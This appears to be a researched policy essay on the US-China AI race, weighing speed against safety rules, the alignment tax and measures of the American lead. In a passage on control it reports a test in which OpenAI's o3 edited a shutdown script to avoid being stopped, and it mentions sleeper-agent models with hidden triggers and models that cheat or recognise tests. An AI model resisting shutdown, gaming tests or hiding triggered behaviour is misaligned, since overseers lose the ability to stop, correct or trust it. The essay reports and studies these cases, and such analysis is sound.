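Trump's policy assumed that speed and wide use bring lasting advantages. Four mechanisms could produce them, and each supports a different kind of speed.

In September 2026, Thiessen reported Brose's claim that a country cannot recover a lost lead once AI builds better AI. Brose also said that the United States must be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but he rules out slowing down. An example with invented numbers shows what he fears. Suppose a country needs 12 months to build its first generation of AI, six for the second, three for the third and six weeks for the fourth. The leader finishes these generations after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months. A follower that starts six months later finishes its first after 18 months and its second after 24. The follower is always six months behind, but it is one generation behind when the leader finishes its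 second and three behind when the leader finishes its fourth, so a gap that hardly mattered at the start could by then decide a war.

Parts of this process have begun. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that automation will raise the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model without human help. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026, and that by August a system called Locus, built on Anthropic's Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. These results, which cover small models and one stage of training, show that AI can do useful work on AI, but not that each generation takes less time to develop than the last.

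**Ecosystems that set standards.** Once programmers have written software for one country's chips and models, and companies have trained their staff on them, switching becomes expensive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the winner will be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly, and that whoever gets there first "will be difficult to supplant", according to TRT World. Microsoft sells that technology, but operating systems and phone networks have shown the same effect. Trump wrote this reasoning into Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which he signed on the day the Plan appeared. The order aims to have American technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide. The Wilson Center found that by late August 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for the export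 programme but had not publicly named any priority packages.

The mechanism is probably stronger for chips than for models, because a company can often replace one AI model with another by changing a few lines of code. The China researcher Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Meta's Llama was once the industry standard among open-weight models, but that Alibaba's Qwen has since overtaken it in popularity. If an early lead in users were as hard to reverse as Smith suggests, Qwen would have had much more trouble overtaking Llama.

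**Learning from failures in use.** Advocates of speed argue that people learn to make AI safe by using it. For this to work, the lessons have to spread. The Plan calls for a "try-first" culture and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies may test AI tools quickly if they share their data and results. Other hospitals can then avoid repeating one hospital's mistake. But companies can learn from a failure only if someone can find its cause. DARPA notes that some of the most serious failures develop over many steps and may start with a small event much earlier. Without tools for tracing such failures, wide deployment would cause many accidents from which companies would learn little.

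Delaying useful AI applications can cost money and lead to preventable deaths. If a diagnostic tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a six-month review would allow 500 of those deaths, and it is worthwhile only if it can be expected to prevent more harm than that. Regulators tend to underestimate the harm from delay because they can identify the victims of a faulty product but not the people whom a delayed product would have saved. This is a strong argument against slow approval of useful applications, but it is not really about a race, since it would hold just as well if China had no AI industry. It is also a weak argument against reviewing a model that could cause irreversible damage, because the possible loss is much larger than the benefit of having the model six months sooner.

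### Building the best model or using AI most widely

Compounding is a reason to build the most capable model quickly, while the other mechanisms are mostly reasons to spread the use of AI at home and abroad. The administration wanted both. In the Plan, it demanded the world's most powerful AI systems but also wrote that the bottleneck was slow adoption, not necessarily a shortage of models.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that great powers rose by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies, and not simply by inventing them first. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that AI competition consists of several contests, over the best models, computing power, foreign markets and standards, and robots, factories and weapons that use AI. A country can lead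 in one and trail in another. Kahl expects an uneven division in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology and put AI into machines. He thinks that outcome became more likely in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip.

Chan similarly describes China's policymakers as less interested in AGI than in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. The Cipher Brief reports that more than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, that developers have made over 180,000 models from Qwen, and that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

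These numbers show a large and active industry, but they are weaker evidence that China is winning at diffusion. Doubao competes mainly for users inside China. A downloaded model may never be used, and most industrial robots do not need the kind of AI that runs chatbots. Chan adds that American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. It would be more informative to compare how much work AI does in similar firms in both countries, and how many foreign governments and companies depend on each country's systems.

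Someone who believes in diffusion can accept some safety rules more easily than someone who believes in a sprint, because if no single threshold brings victory, a country loses little ground by spending a few months testing a frontier model. Rules can also bring in customers who would otherwise wait. The administration listed distrust and the lack of clear standards for managing risk among the reasons hospitals adopt AI slowly. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that the armed forces need models that have been tested, certified and built into working systems, rather than the newest ones. It supports narrow controls on misuse, common safety standards with allies, and guardrails for open-source AI.

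Certification can also be too slow. The American military may take more than a year to certify a model and its vendor. The Chinese government reviews models before their public release, which speeds up their later use, according to The Cipher Brief. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese reviewers also look for banned political content, but it suggests that a review before release need not keep AI out of an economy. The effect depends on how long the review takes and whether customers can rely on the result.

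A country could also slow the most dangerous research and put the effort into using the AI it already has. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes this strategy but leaves open whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. A believer in diffusion would see this as a modest sacrifice, but Brose would see it as giving up the lead that matters.

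However, the diffusion view gives stronger reasons to oppose rules on users. A law requiring every clinic to get approval for every AI tool would barely slow the development of advanced AI but would greatly slow its adoption. Customers also don't always choose the safer model. CAISI and others have found that Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than American ones, yet developers around the world build on them. Chan cites Airbnb, whose chief executive said its customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen because the model is fast, capable and cheap. A wrong answer about a booking is easy to correct, so the argument that trust drives adoption applies better to hospitals, power grids and armies.

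### Mowshowitz's reply: more safety at the margin

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered Sacks in May 2025, soon after the chip-diffusion rule was rescinded. Mowshowitz fears that superintelligence could end human control of the future, and he puts human survival ahead of beating China. But he argued that even people who cared only about beating China should want more work on alignment and security.

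One reason he gave was that companies and agencies will not give important work to systems they cannot trust. Another was that better security keeps China from stealing the models and methods that make up the American lead. He also argued that if Congress passes no rules for AI, courts will apply older laws to it with unpredictable results, and that Americans, who already dislike AI more than the Chinese do, might demand hasty and much harsher rules after a serious accident. He added that most of the measures under discussion mainly called for companies to be open about their safety plans or gave the government the means to test models, neither of which would slow development much.

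His claim is about additional safety spending, not every possible safety measure. He thought the United States spent so little on alignment and security that spending more would speed the country up, and he hoped spending would one day be high enough for safety and speed to conflict. In the extended race model, this means a is above 1 for the first measures a country takes and falls as it adds more. That is easier to believe than a negative alignment tax on every measure, but it leaves open the level of spending at which the conflict begins.

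Speed advocates can reasonably answer that Mowshowitz's argument supports research grants, better security and government testing, but not a licence that keeps a finished model off the market for half a year. Mowshowitz himself thought European-style rules would endanger the American lead. Speed advocates can also ask why the government should pay for reliability if customers want it. DARPA's reply, that companies neglect problems without an early payoff, applies better to military needs than to ordinary business software. Mowshowitz also gave little evidence that distrust holds back adoption more than cost, habit or a lack of skills.

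He was equally critical of the chip sales. He thought the race that mattered was the one to superintelligence, and that Nvidia's share of the chip market was at most a means of winning it. Nvidia could already sell every chip it made to the United States and close allies, so each chip sent to Abu Dhabi left one fewer for a more trustworthy buyer. China did not have enough AI chips for its own companies, so it could hardly have supplied the Gulf instead.

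The administration's best response is that China's shortage of advanced chips may not last. Chan reports that China's chipmakers aim to raise their output of these chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) within one to two years. China would then find it harder to win customers who had already built on Nvidia. This response depends on customers staying with their first supplier, which is more plausible for chips than for models, and on the Gulf states keeping the chips out of Chinese hands.

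### Does compounding favour haste or control?

Brose's mechanism is the strongest reason for speed, but a leader that is far enough ahead can still pause and keep its lead. In the earlier example, suppose the leader stops for three months after its first generation to check its systems. It finishes its fourth generation after 25.5 months instead of 22.5. Its six-month lead has shrunk to three months, but the follower has finished only two generations. If the lead had been only two months, the same pause would have put the leader behind. Because progress compounds, losing the lead does more harm than in an ordinary race, so the length of the lead matters more too.

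As each generation of AI speeds up research on the next, the pace of development also depends more on how long checks take. Suppose a generation takes 12 months to develop, with nine months of research that AI can accelerate and three months of checks by people. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the generation takes 3.9 months, and checks take up more than three quarters of that time. Doubling the research speed again would save about two weeks, while a method that let people do the same checks in one month would save two months. At that stage, the country with better methods of control would develop AI faster as well as more safely.

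A developer can save all three months by skipping the checks, but an AI system with a hidden fault could then pass it on to the successors it helps design and train. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault over ten generations would be about 40%. Reducing the 5% to 1% would lower that to about 10%. These figures are illustrative and assume that the chances are independent, but they show why small risks matter more when each system helps build the next. Anthropic, which is automating its own research, says in *When AI builds itself* that if systems can build their successors, how people secure and monitor them becomes much more important.

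Advocates of speed may answer that automatic tests can replace most human checks. This works best where a computer can score the result, as on PostTrainBench. Even there, the benchmark's creators verified Locus's results and checked whether the system had cheated, according to Clark. Tests for unwanted goals in a new model are much harder to score, particularly if the model can recognise a test.

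If Brose is right, a long compulsory pause is a serious risk for a country with a short lead. But research on control is also urgent, because each new generation of AI would leave less time to apply the findings. That would make it hard to justify taking more than ten months to turn the Plan's paragraph on control into a research agenda.

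## The claim that alignment makes AI more capable, 2025

Five months before the Action Plan appeared, AE Studio was already arguing that alignment research would make American AI more capable. Rosenblatt's essay of February 2025, which compares alignment to military-grade engineering, lists ten research papers as evidence that supposed safety measures also improve performance. A second version of the essay compares alignment to clean energy. In June, Rosenblatt (2025) made the argument in the Wall Street Journal in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*. On 1 December, The Wall Street Journal (2025) published *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, in which Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) applied the argument to the armed forces.

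The claim grew stronger during the year. In February, Rosenblatt wrote that nobody expects every alignment method to make AI more capable, but that the evidence was good enough to reject the assumption that safety always comes with a tradeoff. In June, he credited RLHF alone with adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI. By December, he and Cameron Berg, a research director at AE Studio, were writing that alignment research "accelerates AI capabilities" and that whoever solves its problems wins the race.

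AE Studio does alignment research and could benefit from the funding that all three pieces call for. But other researchers wrote the ten papers, and anyone can check their findings.

### How human feedback made GPT-3 useful

RLHF is Rosenblatt's main example. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more ideas for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. The method had three steps:

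1. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model gave several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. A learning algorithm then adjusted the first model's weights so that answers with high scores became more likely.

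The contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. Contractors who had not helped with the training had similar preferences. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models.

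However, RLHF lowered the model's scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still scored lower in reading comprehension and translation.

One of Rosenblatt's ten papers, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), proposes reducing such losses by averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), averaging worked better than the other remedies in the 2023 study, but a slight loss remained.

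These losses mattered little to OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted the model to write text and suggest ideas. Only about 18% of their requests resembled the classification and question-answering tasks common in standard tests. So RLHF had a negative alignment tax by the customers' measure, even though it lowered performance on the researchers' tests.

Rosenblatt also claims in the June article that aligned AI does better on real-world tasks more than 70% of the time, but cites no study. The figure resembles the 71% in the InstructGPT paper. If that is the source, it measures people's preferences between answers, which are weaker evidence than success at real work.

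RLHF also gave users more control over the model, including users who wanted something harmful. InstructGPT followed explicit limits, such as a maximum length, more often than GPT-3. When it had to work only from a given text, its output included made-up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction the difference disappeared, and when both models were instructed to write toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

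### What four of the papers tested

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) report gains in both usefulness and safety. They trained a small model to rewrite the answers of a larger one, first by having it copy good answers unchanged and then by training it on questions with original and corrected answers. They then attached it to 11 other models, including GPT-4, without retraining any of them.

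The version with 7 billion parameters made answers 23.8% more harmless on average. Ji and colleagues give two figures for helpfulness, 68.9% in the paper's summary and 21.9% in its results. The averages in their table show that the higher figure comes from tests of empathy and reasoning in ordinary conversations, while the lower one comes from the same two question sets as the harmlessness score. The lower figure is therefore fairer to compare with the gain in harmlessness. Two of Meta's Llama 2 models, which already had safety training, became about 6% less helpful on one of those sets.

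*Aligner* is good evidence that one method can improve both qualities. But a separate small model makes the corrections, so anyone who has the main model's weights can leave the small model out. The small model also has to detect a harmful answer before it can fix it, which may be hard if the main model is much more capable.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to criticise answers, many of them wrong, instead of imitating correct ones. GPT-4o wrote the 50,000 critiques they learned from. Their average scores on six mathematics tests were 3.5 to 10.4 points higher than with the best imitation training. One model came within a point of another model's score after eight GPU-hours of training (one hour on eight chips), compared with 1,152 for the other model.

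This is a large gain in efficiency, but the main experiments cover mathematics, science and general instruction-following, not safety. On a strict test of following instructions, the model scored 0.335, while the version that Alibaba, its Chinese developer, trained for this purpose scored 0.333. A model that is good at finding mistakes could help people supervise other AI systems, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

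In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a new method of steering language models. Steering controls a model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal activity while it runs, for example to make it write more about a subject. Their method builds these patterns from features that people can interpret, and it steered two of Google's Gemma 2 models more effectively than older methods did. However, every method they tried had a trade-off between the strength of the steering and the model's general abilities.

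*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), the last of the ten papers, is about planning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro writes many candidate plans, a program scores them, and the model combines and improves the best ones. This method solved more than 98% of the problems in two planning tests. Rosenblatt describes this as aligning the process by which a model reaches its answers. But the method should improve any plan that a program can score, including harmful ones.

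By Rosenblatt's descriptions, four of the ten papers mainly report better results in mathematics, common sense or planning. He can still call this alignment, because a model that gives a correct proof when asked for one is doing what the user wants. But then almost any improvement in AI would count as alignment, and the claim that alignment makes AI more capable would be true by definition.

### Safety tests that measure capability

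Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Safetywashing*, before Rosenblatt wrote his essay. They use the term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. To find out which safety tests allow it, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety test.

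The table gives some of the results. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% would mean one was the reverse of the other. On every test, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
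| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench behaves like a capability test. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests mostly track capability. They also discuss the objection that much alignment work is really "business alignment", which teaches models to summarise, write code and edit text the way customers like. Some safety tests correlate negatively with capability, which is a bigger problem for Rosenblatt's argument because it suggests that some safety problems grow as models become more capable.

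Defenders of alignment research reply that an AI's abilities are different from how easily people can direct it at a goal, which some of them call its "aimability". They add that a system in a new situation may keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues don't accept this as a defence of the existing tests. They argue that if such failures persist as models become more capable, then tests on which more capable models reliably score better don't measure those failures.

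Another possible reply is that a correlation across many models does not show what a method does to one of them. In the InstructGPT experiment, OpenAI started from GPT-3 and changed only the later training, and people preferred a small model trained this way to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Greater general capability cannot explain that result. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can hold the model constant, but point out that people tend to drop such precautions once a test becomes popular. They prefer tests on which capability alone cannot raise the score.

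If the government paid companies for high scores on MT-Bench, a company could earn the money by training a larger model.

### Safety training and reasoning models

After Rosenblatt's February essay, researchers tested whether safety training harms reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reasoning model that other researchers had built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe replies. One dataset, DirectRefusal, teaches the model to refuse after a short, fixed thought, while the other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning.

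They measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science. They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

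Safety training lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 7 points with SafeChain and 31 with DirectRefusal. SafeChain's creators had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues say their results contradict this. None of the three models built from the original Qwen model is both more accurate and safer than it.

The drop in capability varied from model to model. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only one point on the science test after SafeChain training, but it still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the questions, down from 50.7%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points and became slightly more likely to give harmful answers.

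These experiments were small, and safety training came after reasoning training as a separate stage. A large company can mix the two or use much more varied examples. Huang and colleagues also define harm broadly. They count a correct answer to a question about a Spanish swear word as a failure, although many users would find a refusal annoying.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the tax:

- **Better examples.** *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) blames training examples that people or other models wrote, and proposes to rewrite them so that they resemble the model's own way of reasoning. This fits DeepSeek's small loss, because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples.
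- **Earlier training.** *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data to the first stage of a model's training, long before anyone teaches it to refuse. It reports better alignment with a "marginal effect on general capabilities", which its authors hope to remove with small changes.
- **Checkable rewards.** *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers in ways that can be verified. It counts any fall in reasoning below the model's earlier level as a tax, and aims to make the model safer without such a fall.

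Reviews of this research disagree about whether the alignment tax is unavoidable. The 2025 survey defines it as an inevitable loss of general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The second view is easier to defend because the size of the loss depends heavily on the training data.

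All three methods are meant to bring the tax close to zero, while Rosenblatt hopes for a negative tax. The control argument does not depend on a negative tax, because in the extended race model safety stops slowing a country down once *a* reaches 1, which is a tax of zero.

### Needless refusals and forgone training

Refusing a user who wants nothing harmful makes the product worse without making anyone safer, and better alignment can prevent such refusals. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes refused in ways that were neither helpful nor particularly harmless, and their small model improved these answers by adding information.

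Other kinds of caution involve a tradeoff. When OpenAI's researchers told InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" if it was unsure, it tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. A hospital might pay for a model that answers this way, but a novelist looking for ideas would probably switch to another one.

Developers also sacrifice capability when they avoid effective training to keep a model safe, which is the trade-off that advocates of speed have in mind. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised accuracy by 22.6 points but made harmful answers more than three times as common. A developer that had avoided this training for safety would have given up all of that gain. Safety training afterwards sacrifices less accuracy, but SafeChain left the model almost twice as likely to give harmful answers as the original Qwen model.

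### Control of more capable systems

Getting today's chatbot to follow instructions is a different task from keeping control of a system that understands more than its supervisors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly addressing the problems of aligning superhuman systems. They thought work on existing models was still the best way to learn, and that RLHF could become part of later methods. That hope is reasonable, but it does not resolve the Center for AI Policy's objection that RLHF needs people who are better judges than the model.

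Rosenblatt's own examples show that a model can be useful without being controllable. His June article describes a test in which the nonprofit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it down. The model edited the script to prevent this in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7% of the time.

A plain instruction prevented most of the sabotage, but a 7% failure rate would still be unacceptable in a weapon. Palisade suspects that training models to solve mathematics and coding problems teaches them to get around obstacles. If so, some of the training that makes models more useful also makes them harder to stop.

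Companies already pay for instruction-following because customers notice it. They have less reason to pay for a shutdown procedure that no model can get around. In their December article, Rosenblatt and Berg write, as DARPA did later, that private laboratories leave critical security problems unsolved because the problems "lack commercial importance", and that the government must therefore fund the research directly.

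Proponents of safety as a United States advantage claim that alignment research speeds up capabilities, which would give companies a reason to pay for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought benefits quickly, so it is weak evidence that research on neglected alignment problems would do so too.

Both claims can be true, because a method can be worth more to a country than to the company that invents it. OpenAI published its recipe for InstructGPT, and its competitors use RLHF too, so OpenAI did not keep all the benefits of its research. Companies tend to spend too little on research that others can copy, even if it is profitable for the industry as a whole. This is a standard argument for funding science, and it does not depend on alignment having a negative tax. The argument also does not favour one country, since *Aligner* came from Peking University.

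Customers may also begin to pay for solutions to some neglected problems. Someone who uses a chatbot for a few minutes can check its work, but someone who leaves an AI agent alone for a week has more reason to care whether it can be corrected and stopped. How much customers will pay for that is uncertain, but it would test Rosenblatt's theory better than whether they liked InstructGPT.

### Fighter jets, guided bombs and solar panels

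Rosenblatt supports his case with three comparisons. The first is the F-16, which a group of reformers known as the Fighter Mafia promoted in the 1970s. They wanted a light, agile aircraft when military leaders preferred heavy ones, and the F-16 became a worldwide success. Rosenblatt treats lightness as a constraint that turned out to be an advantage. But the reformers wanted a light aircraft because they expected it to win dogfights. They and the military leaders disagreed about how to get the best performance, not about whether to give up performance for safety.

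The F-16's flight controls are a closer parallel. Its designers made the aircraft slightly unstable so that it could manoeuvre better, and relied on computers to keep it steady. Without those computers, a pilot could not have used the added agility. The aircraft illustrates the control argument's first premise, though its designers could measure how it behaved and a pilot would quickly notice if the controls failed.

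His second comparison is with precision weapons, whose guidance systems went from expensive prototypes to affordable parts. The third, in the clean-energy version of the essay, is with solar power, whose price fell from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30.

In all three cases, governments paid for much of the early development or bought the early products. The United States Air Force funded the F-16 prototypes and the first laser-guided bombs because it wanted to use them. The American space programme bought solar cells for satellites when the cells were far too expensive for houses, and subsidies in countries such as Japan and Germany later created a larger market. China now makes most of the world's solar panels, so paying for a technology's early development does not guarantee that a country will lead the industry.

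By contrast, a private company used RLHF to develop InstructGPT for its own customers, who could see the improvement immediately. The comparisons therefore fit the neglected problems much better than they fit RLHF, Rosenblatt's main example. The Pentagon could be the first customer for reliable shutdown procedures, as it was for guided bombs. Rosenblatt and Berg want the Pentagon to require alignment research in its major AI contracts, several of which had ceilings of $200 million each.

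However, alignment cannot yet be measured the way guided bombs and solar panels can. The Air Force could drop a bomb on a test range and measure how far it landed from the target, and a buyer of solar panels can measure the electricity they produce. Rosenblatt and Berg warn of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Such a model can pass every test that leaves out the trigger, and the Pentagon would pay for it as if it were safe.

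## What safety costs and how large the American lead is

Even if some alignment work makes AI more capable, safety rules add to developers' expenses and slow them down. Whether a rule endangers the American lead depends on the size of these burdens and the size of the lead. In November 2025 Scott Alexander estimated both in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Like advocates of speed, he accepts that there is a race and wants the United States to win it.

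### Alexander's estimate

Alexander divides the race into computing power, models and applications. Companies use computing power to train models, then build the models into applications. Today these are mostly things like internet search, but they could later include factories and weapons.

He says the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. The United States also leads in models, because their quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train them, and each country soon copies or steals the other's better methods. He expects China to do best in applications. Its strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", is to stay a year or two behind in models for the decade it needs to catch up in chips. Meanwhile, it would put its slightly weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting.

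Alexander then estimates the cost of the rules that safety advocates were asking for, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year, so he assumes a large company would need $25 million. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

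People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for what advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2% increase in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold.

Alexander doesn't convert the loss into time, but his figures allow it. If every tenfold increase in computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, a 2% increase is worth log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of that time, which is three to six days. He also considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that there will be ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much, the advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold, and the United States would lose about four to seven months. He concedes that this could change the outcome of a close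 race.

Selling chips to China would shrink the American lead much more than safety rules would. Alexander cites projections by the think tank IFP for the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. On the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, roughly 80 times as much as the safety rules would. The comparison is rough, since IFP's figures cover one year's additions and Alexander's tenfold advantage is a total. But only a very large error would make the effect of the safety rules the larger one. Alexander criticises people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race while supporting chip sales.

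Alexander also doubts that the rules would slow the United States down relative to China. Like Mowshowitz, he expects safety rules to help keep Chinese spies out of data centres and to make an accident, and the harsh laws that would follow it, less likely. He adds that chips that report their location are harder to smuggle, and that if Washington takes safety seriously, Chinese officials who want to do the same may find it easier to make their case. He concludes that it is too early to know whether the rules would narrow or widen the American lead.

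He puts no numbers on these benefits, and the government could track chips or secure data centres without adopting any other safety rule. His conclusion covers only rules for the developers of the largest models. He is much more worried about laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and offer people an appeal. Such laws slow AI applications, where he thinks China is strongest.

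Alexander's figure for computing power looks reasonable a year later. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a study estimating that, if the United States tightens its controls, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The paper also cites an analysis estimating that Nvidia will produce 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, in 2026 and 50 times as much in 2027. That comparison leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

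His estimate of a one-to-two-year lead has proved less accurate, because most measurements in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind. If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only six months, extra costs of 2% set American developers back by less than two days. But any rule that makes a developer wait matters more when the lead is this short.

### Why the measures of the lead disagree

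A developer with less computing power can partly make up for it by copying a leading model, sometimes with little data. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models. This kind of copying, called distillation, cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and still requires advanced chips, so it shortens the American lead without removing it.

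The American lead looks smallest when measured by test scores. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. Its percentages compare ratings from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the American model had 1,500 points and the Chinese one 1,460, the gap would be 2.7%, and users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. But the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to both would cut the gap to 1.6% even though users' votes stayed the same.

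In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks, had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Differences shrink as models approach the maximum of 100, but DeepSeek's model still lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

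Other tests gave a much larger gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the leading American model scored 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, while the leading Chinese model scored 47. The gap also depends on the skill being tested. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks.

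A lag in months, meaning the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current level, is easier to interpret. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind.

Different tests explain part of this difference, and timing can explain more. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind when it releases a model and releases its next one six months later. If nobody else in China releases anything better in between, the lag grows to ten months before it falls again. CAISI also compares only publicly released models, so it leaves out systems such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected partners that April.

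Nobody has a comparable number for deployment. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports results that favour China on AI in the physical world, such as robots and factories. Anthropic counters that businesses adopt China's open-weight models less than the closed American ones, and Bloomberg Intelligence says China's AI industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Which country is ahead therefore depends on whether one counts robots or revenue.

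| Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 11 to 1, if controls tighten | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Users' votes | 2.7% | Stanford, 2026 |
| LiveBench | 3% | The Business Times, October 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 65 against 47 | Ahmed, November 2026 |
| Delay of open-weight models | 4 months | Epoch, May 2026 |
| Delay of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI, April 2026 |
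| Delay of GLM-5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch, in Ahmed, November 2026 |
| Deployment | No agreed figure | |

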